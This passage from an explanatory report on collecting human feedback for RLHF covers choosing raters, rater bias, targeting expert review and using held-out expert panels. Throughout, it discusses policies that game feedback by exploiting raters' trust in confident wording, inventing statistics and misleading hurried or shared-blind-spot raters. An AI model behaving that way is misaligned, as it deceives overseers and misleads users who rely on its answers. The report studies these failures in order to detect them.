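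Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose the question and the teacher together, taking the combination that should narrow the uncertainty about the reward most. With Δ for the reward gap between two answers and c for the teacher's reliability, the information that one pick gives about the gap is proportional to

c² × σ(cΔ) × ( 1 − σ(cΔ) )

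For a given difference in quality between two answers, a teacher's choice provides the most information when the teacher picks the better answer about 92% of the time. A teacher who picks it 99.8% of the time provides only a fifth as much, because such consistent choices show which answer is better but not by how much. Liu, Shi and Sun conclude that a developer should not ask only lawyers about legal answers.

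That advice is risky when gaming is a concern. The formula assumes that less reliable teachers make random errors. Laypeople who trust confident wording err systematically, and collecting more of their choices would teach the policy to exploit that error. Both methods also assume that all teachers share one reward, so neither accounts for genuine disagreement.

The gains on real data are modest so far. Liu, Shi and Sun trained reward models on 5,000 comparisons from PRISM, a public dataset that records who rated what, and used them to choose among existing responses. The chosen responses had an average human score of 69.7 with their method for selecting questions and teachers, compared with 68.7 with random selection.

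*A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021) warns that early estimates of experts' reliability can be wrong and lead to poor choices later about whom to ask. A developer can reduce this risk by assigning questions at random at first. Continuing to assign some at random would also make it harder for a policy to learn which kind of expert judges which topic.

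### What to show experts and what to record

Physicians disagreed roughly twice as often when a question left out information, so supplying the missing facts may be the easiest improvement. For the 58-year-old, those facts would include any history of diabetes or stroke.

These facts should come from a medical record or another independent source, because help from an AI can sway a rater. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants received different kinds of supporting information while judging AI answers, 70% of which were correct. Those who got support from a language model accepted more answers and trusted the AI more.

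Experts also need enough time to read each item. *Pander Score* (2026) reports that the median rater in one of its tasks spent 49 seconds on an item that takes about 82 seconds to read at normal speed.

Recording reasons can show that some conflicts are not real. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a study of toxic comments, annotators gave identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. They then reviewed their differences, corrected errors and marked answers that were different but equally correct. After that, agreement was at least 72% on every question.

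The record should also include who gave each judgment, which HelpSteer2 leaves out. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) is a better model. It kept the annotator's labels, timing and edits, along with the AI's suggestions, for each of 180 video-labelling sessions, so that others can study how the suggestions affected disagreement.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

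Developers often treat agreement as a sign of quality. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI filtered the raters for InstructGPT by agreement, while Anthropic did not in its 2022 work. Such a filter can remove careless raters, but it can't reveal an error that all the raters make.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that working conditions could cause errors of this kind. Raters who spend long periods on distressing material might come to prefer replies that validate feelings immediately and put off practical advice. If strain affects a share f of the picks and raises the chance of choosing such a reply by δ, then

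P_recorded = P + f × δ

If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47, a reward gap of 0.12. At β = 8, that gap multiplies the odds of such replies by 2.6, which raises a base rate of 20% to about 40%.

Hiring more raters under the same conditions doesn't reduce the shift. If their judgments are correlated, it also adds less information than hiring the same number of independent raters would. For groups of n raters with a correlation of ρ within each group, the effective number of raters is the actual number divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

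These figures are illustrative, and nobody has yet shown that the effect occurs in preference data. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) asked judges to pick the human-written text from a pair, and their results barely changed between the start and end of a session. But one session with ordinary texts is a weak test of the effects of prolonged exposure to distressing material.

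If the hypothesis is right, the usual test of a reward model would miss the problem, because the test labels come from the same raters as the training labels. To detect it, a developer would have to compare raters who work under different conditions, ideally assigned at random.

Automated judges can share blind spots too. *Too Late to Prune* (2026) had human experts and a panel of language models rate proposals from teams that got access to AI early or late in their work. The models' ratings were consistent with one another but showed no difference between the two groups of teams, whereas the experts' ratings showed differences of 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations.

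### Where to spend scarce expert time

Experts can judge only a small fraction of what a policy writes. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, direct them to answers on which the base policy and the reward model conflict. Their Proxy-Policy Alignment Conflict Score (PACS) for an answer y to question x is

PACS(x, y) = | ( r(x, y) − m_r ) / s_r − ( log π_base(y|x) − m_π ) / s_π |

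Here m_r and s_r are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for several answers to the same question, and m_π and s_π are the same for the log-probabilities. If an answer's reward is two standard deviations above the mean and its log-probability is one below, its PACS is 3. The procedure is:

1. Sample several answers to each question from the base policy (eight in the main experiments).
2. Rank them by reward and by probability. Take the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and subtract the share that they put in opposite orders.
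3. Select the question if this figure is below one threshold and the average PACS of its answers is above another.
4. If there are too many answers for the experts, keep those from the questions with the highest average PACS.
5. Collect the experts' judgments, refit the reward model, retrain the policy and repeat with the new policy.

To imitate a flawed reward model, Liu, Khajavi and colleagues trained a base policy on seven categories of harm and a smaller reward model on eight, with only one category in common. They ran a similar test for helpfulness. A stronger reward model replaced the human experts, and these are the average scores with the strictest PACS threshold in each test:

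| Extra feedback | Safety test (lower is safer) | Helpfulness test (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.92 | −2.32 |
| On randomly chosen answers | −0.64 | 1.03 |
| On the same number of high-conflict answers | −2.90 | 3.36 |

Stricter thresholds selected fewer answers but gave better results. The paper credits this to better targeting, but random selection also improved as the number of answers fell, from 2.27 to −0.64 on safety, so targeting can't be the whole explanation. The method's advantage over random selection of the same number of answers is better evidence for it. Results were similar when GPT-4o replaced the experts, but no human experts took part.

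PACS measures conflict between the base policy and the reward model, not between experts. It would flag a reply with an invented statistic if the base policy rarely wrote such replies and the reward model scored them highly. It could easily miss confident wording that the base policy already uses often and the reward model slightly overrates, since the two models then agree. It also misses answers that don't appear in the sample. An answer with a probability of 1% has only about an 8% chance of appearing when eight answers are sampled, though later rounds would find it more often if training had made it more common.

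Disagreement between several language models can also help decide which answers experts should review. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) had models from three companies label 825 utterances that experts had already labelled. The models' majority label was less accurate where the models disagreed. Asking models to imitate particular experts produced little variation. Either method should leave some expert time for randomly chosen answers, because disagreement does not reveal errors that the models share.

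### The held-out panel

Even with better feedback, a developer needs a *held-out panel* to tell whether a policy is gaming that feedback. This is a group of experts whose judgments are used only to check the trained policy, never to train it. The panel should have more time and information than the training raters, such as twenty minutes per answer, the patient's record and access to the literature.

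Earlier tests used parts of this design. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked raters who had supplied no training data to compare InstructGPT with the older GPT-3. These new raters preferred InstructGPT about as often as the training raters did. Reward models predicted the choices of raters outside their training data with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for raters whose data they were trained on. This is good evidence that the model had not just learned particular people's quirks. But the paper doesn't mention giving the new raters extra time or information, so a trick that worked on one hurried group could have worked on the other.

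*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) uses *sandwiching*, in which non-experts try to align a model and experts then judge the result. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the gap between the results of non-expert and expert supervision as the measure of success. Researchers also separate training from checking in automated tests. In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), one program's score guides an image generator's training, and other evaluators score the generator only at the end.

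Suppose that a developer measures approval before and after training:

| Group | Base policy | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training raters | 60% | 75% | +15 points |
| Held-out panel | 58% | 59% | +1 point |

If the policy were gaming feedback, it would have learned to write answers that persuade hurried raters, and experts who checked those answers would find almost no improvement. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, raters with three minutes per question were misled in much the same way.

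### Gaming or a different standard?

The same figures could also come from genuine disagreement between the training raters and the panel, even if the policy fooled no one. Suppose the training raters dislike disclaimers and the panel considers them essential. A policy that drops disclaimers while improving in other ways would please the training raters much more, but for the panel the gains and losses might cancel out.

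A baseline comparison helps to separate the two explanations. Before training, both groups judge the same answers from the base policy. The developer compares their verdicts answer by answer, since groups with overall figures of 60% and 58% could still disagree on many answers. If the groups disagree about disclaimers at this stage, their standards differ. If they agree on most of the base policy's answers and disagree only about the trained policy's, gaming is more likely. However, their standards could still differ if the base policy almost always included a disclaimer, because the groups would then have had little to disagree about.

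A mixed panel gives stronger evidence. The developer takes experts from both groups and randomly assigns each to work either under the training conditions or with the panel's extra time and information. The two explanations then predict different approval rates for the trained policy, roughly as follows:

| Experts and conditions | If hurried raters are misled | If standards differ |
|---|---|---|
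| Training raters, training conditions | 75% | 75% |
| Training raters, extra time and information | 60% | 74% |
| Panel members, training conditions | 74% | 60% |
| Panel members, extra time and information | 59% | 59% |

When raters are misled, their approval depends on the conditions under which they rate, whereas when their standards differ, approval depends on who is rating. Real results may well show some of both, and raters' recorded reasons can help distinguish them. For example, an expert who withdraws approval after finding that a statistic is invented has corrected an error, while one who still wants a disclaimer after reading everything holds a different standard.

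Groups of judges may also use the answer options differently, which can look like gaming. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a trained policy beat its base in 63.3% of comparisons by majority vote of language model judges, but in only 50.7% by majority vote of human annotators. The humans declared ties more often, in 41% of their verdicts compared with 23% for the model judges. With ties excluded, the policy won 83% of comparisons with the model judges and 85% with the humans.

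### How many answers the panel must judge

A small panel could produce a gap by chance. To compare two approval rates, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

independent answers, where p is the average approval rate and d is the gap to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, known as 80% power. For a 10-point gap near 70% approval, n is about 330 per group. Halving the gap to 5 points quadruples it to about 1,300. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula of this type for comparing language models.

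The 330 figure applies to two groups judging one policy. The worked example compares two changes, which involves four approval rates, each with its own sampling error. Detecting the example's 14-point difference with the same power takes about 365 independent answers per rate.

The 330 answers provide less information if they are related. For example, ten answers to each of 33 questions, with a correlation of 0.1 within each question, provide only about as much information as 174 independent answers. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, offers simulations for some cases in which results are not independent. A developer can also reduce the noise by having the same experts judge both policies' answers in random order, without telling them which policy wrote which, so that differences in the experts' overall strictness largely cancel.

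### Costs and blind spots

At twenty minutes per answer, the panel's 730 judgments would take about 243 hours of expert time, which is expensive for a small laboratory but affordable for a large one.

Extra information can also make the panel unfair. If the record shows an earlier stroke that the patient never mentioned to the chatbot, the panel may reject advice that was sensible given the question. The panel should judge how well the policy handled missing information, for instance whether it asked about earlier illnesses.

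The panel becomes less useful each time a developer acts on its verdicts. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a policy, each with a true approval rate of 59%, and keeps the one that scores best on 330 answers. Luck alone would raise that version's score to about 64%. If some versions exploit a weakness of the panel, this selection favours them too, even though no panel judgment enters the training data. Fresh questions and new panel members reduce both problems but cost more.

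A policy can also learn to satisfy both groups if they share a weakness. Suppose an invented statistic matches what most psychiatrists already believe, so even panel members with twenty minutes don't look it up. Approval might then rise from 60% to 75% among the training raters and from 58% to 73% on the panel, as it would if the policy had improved. The developer could add answers with known errors to the panel's work and count how many errors the panel catches, but this tests only for kinds of error that someone has thought of.
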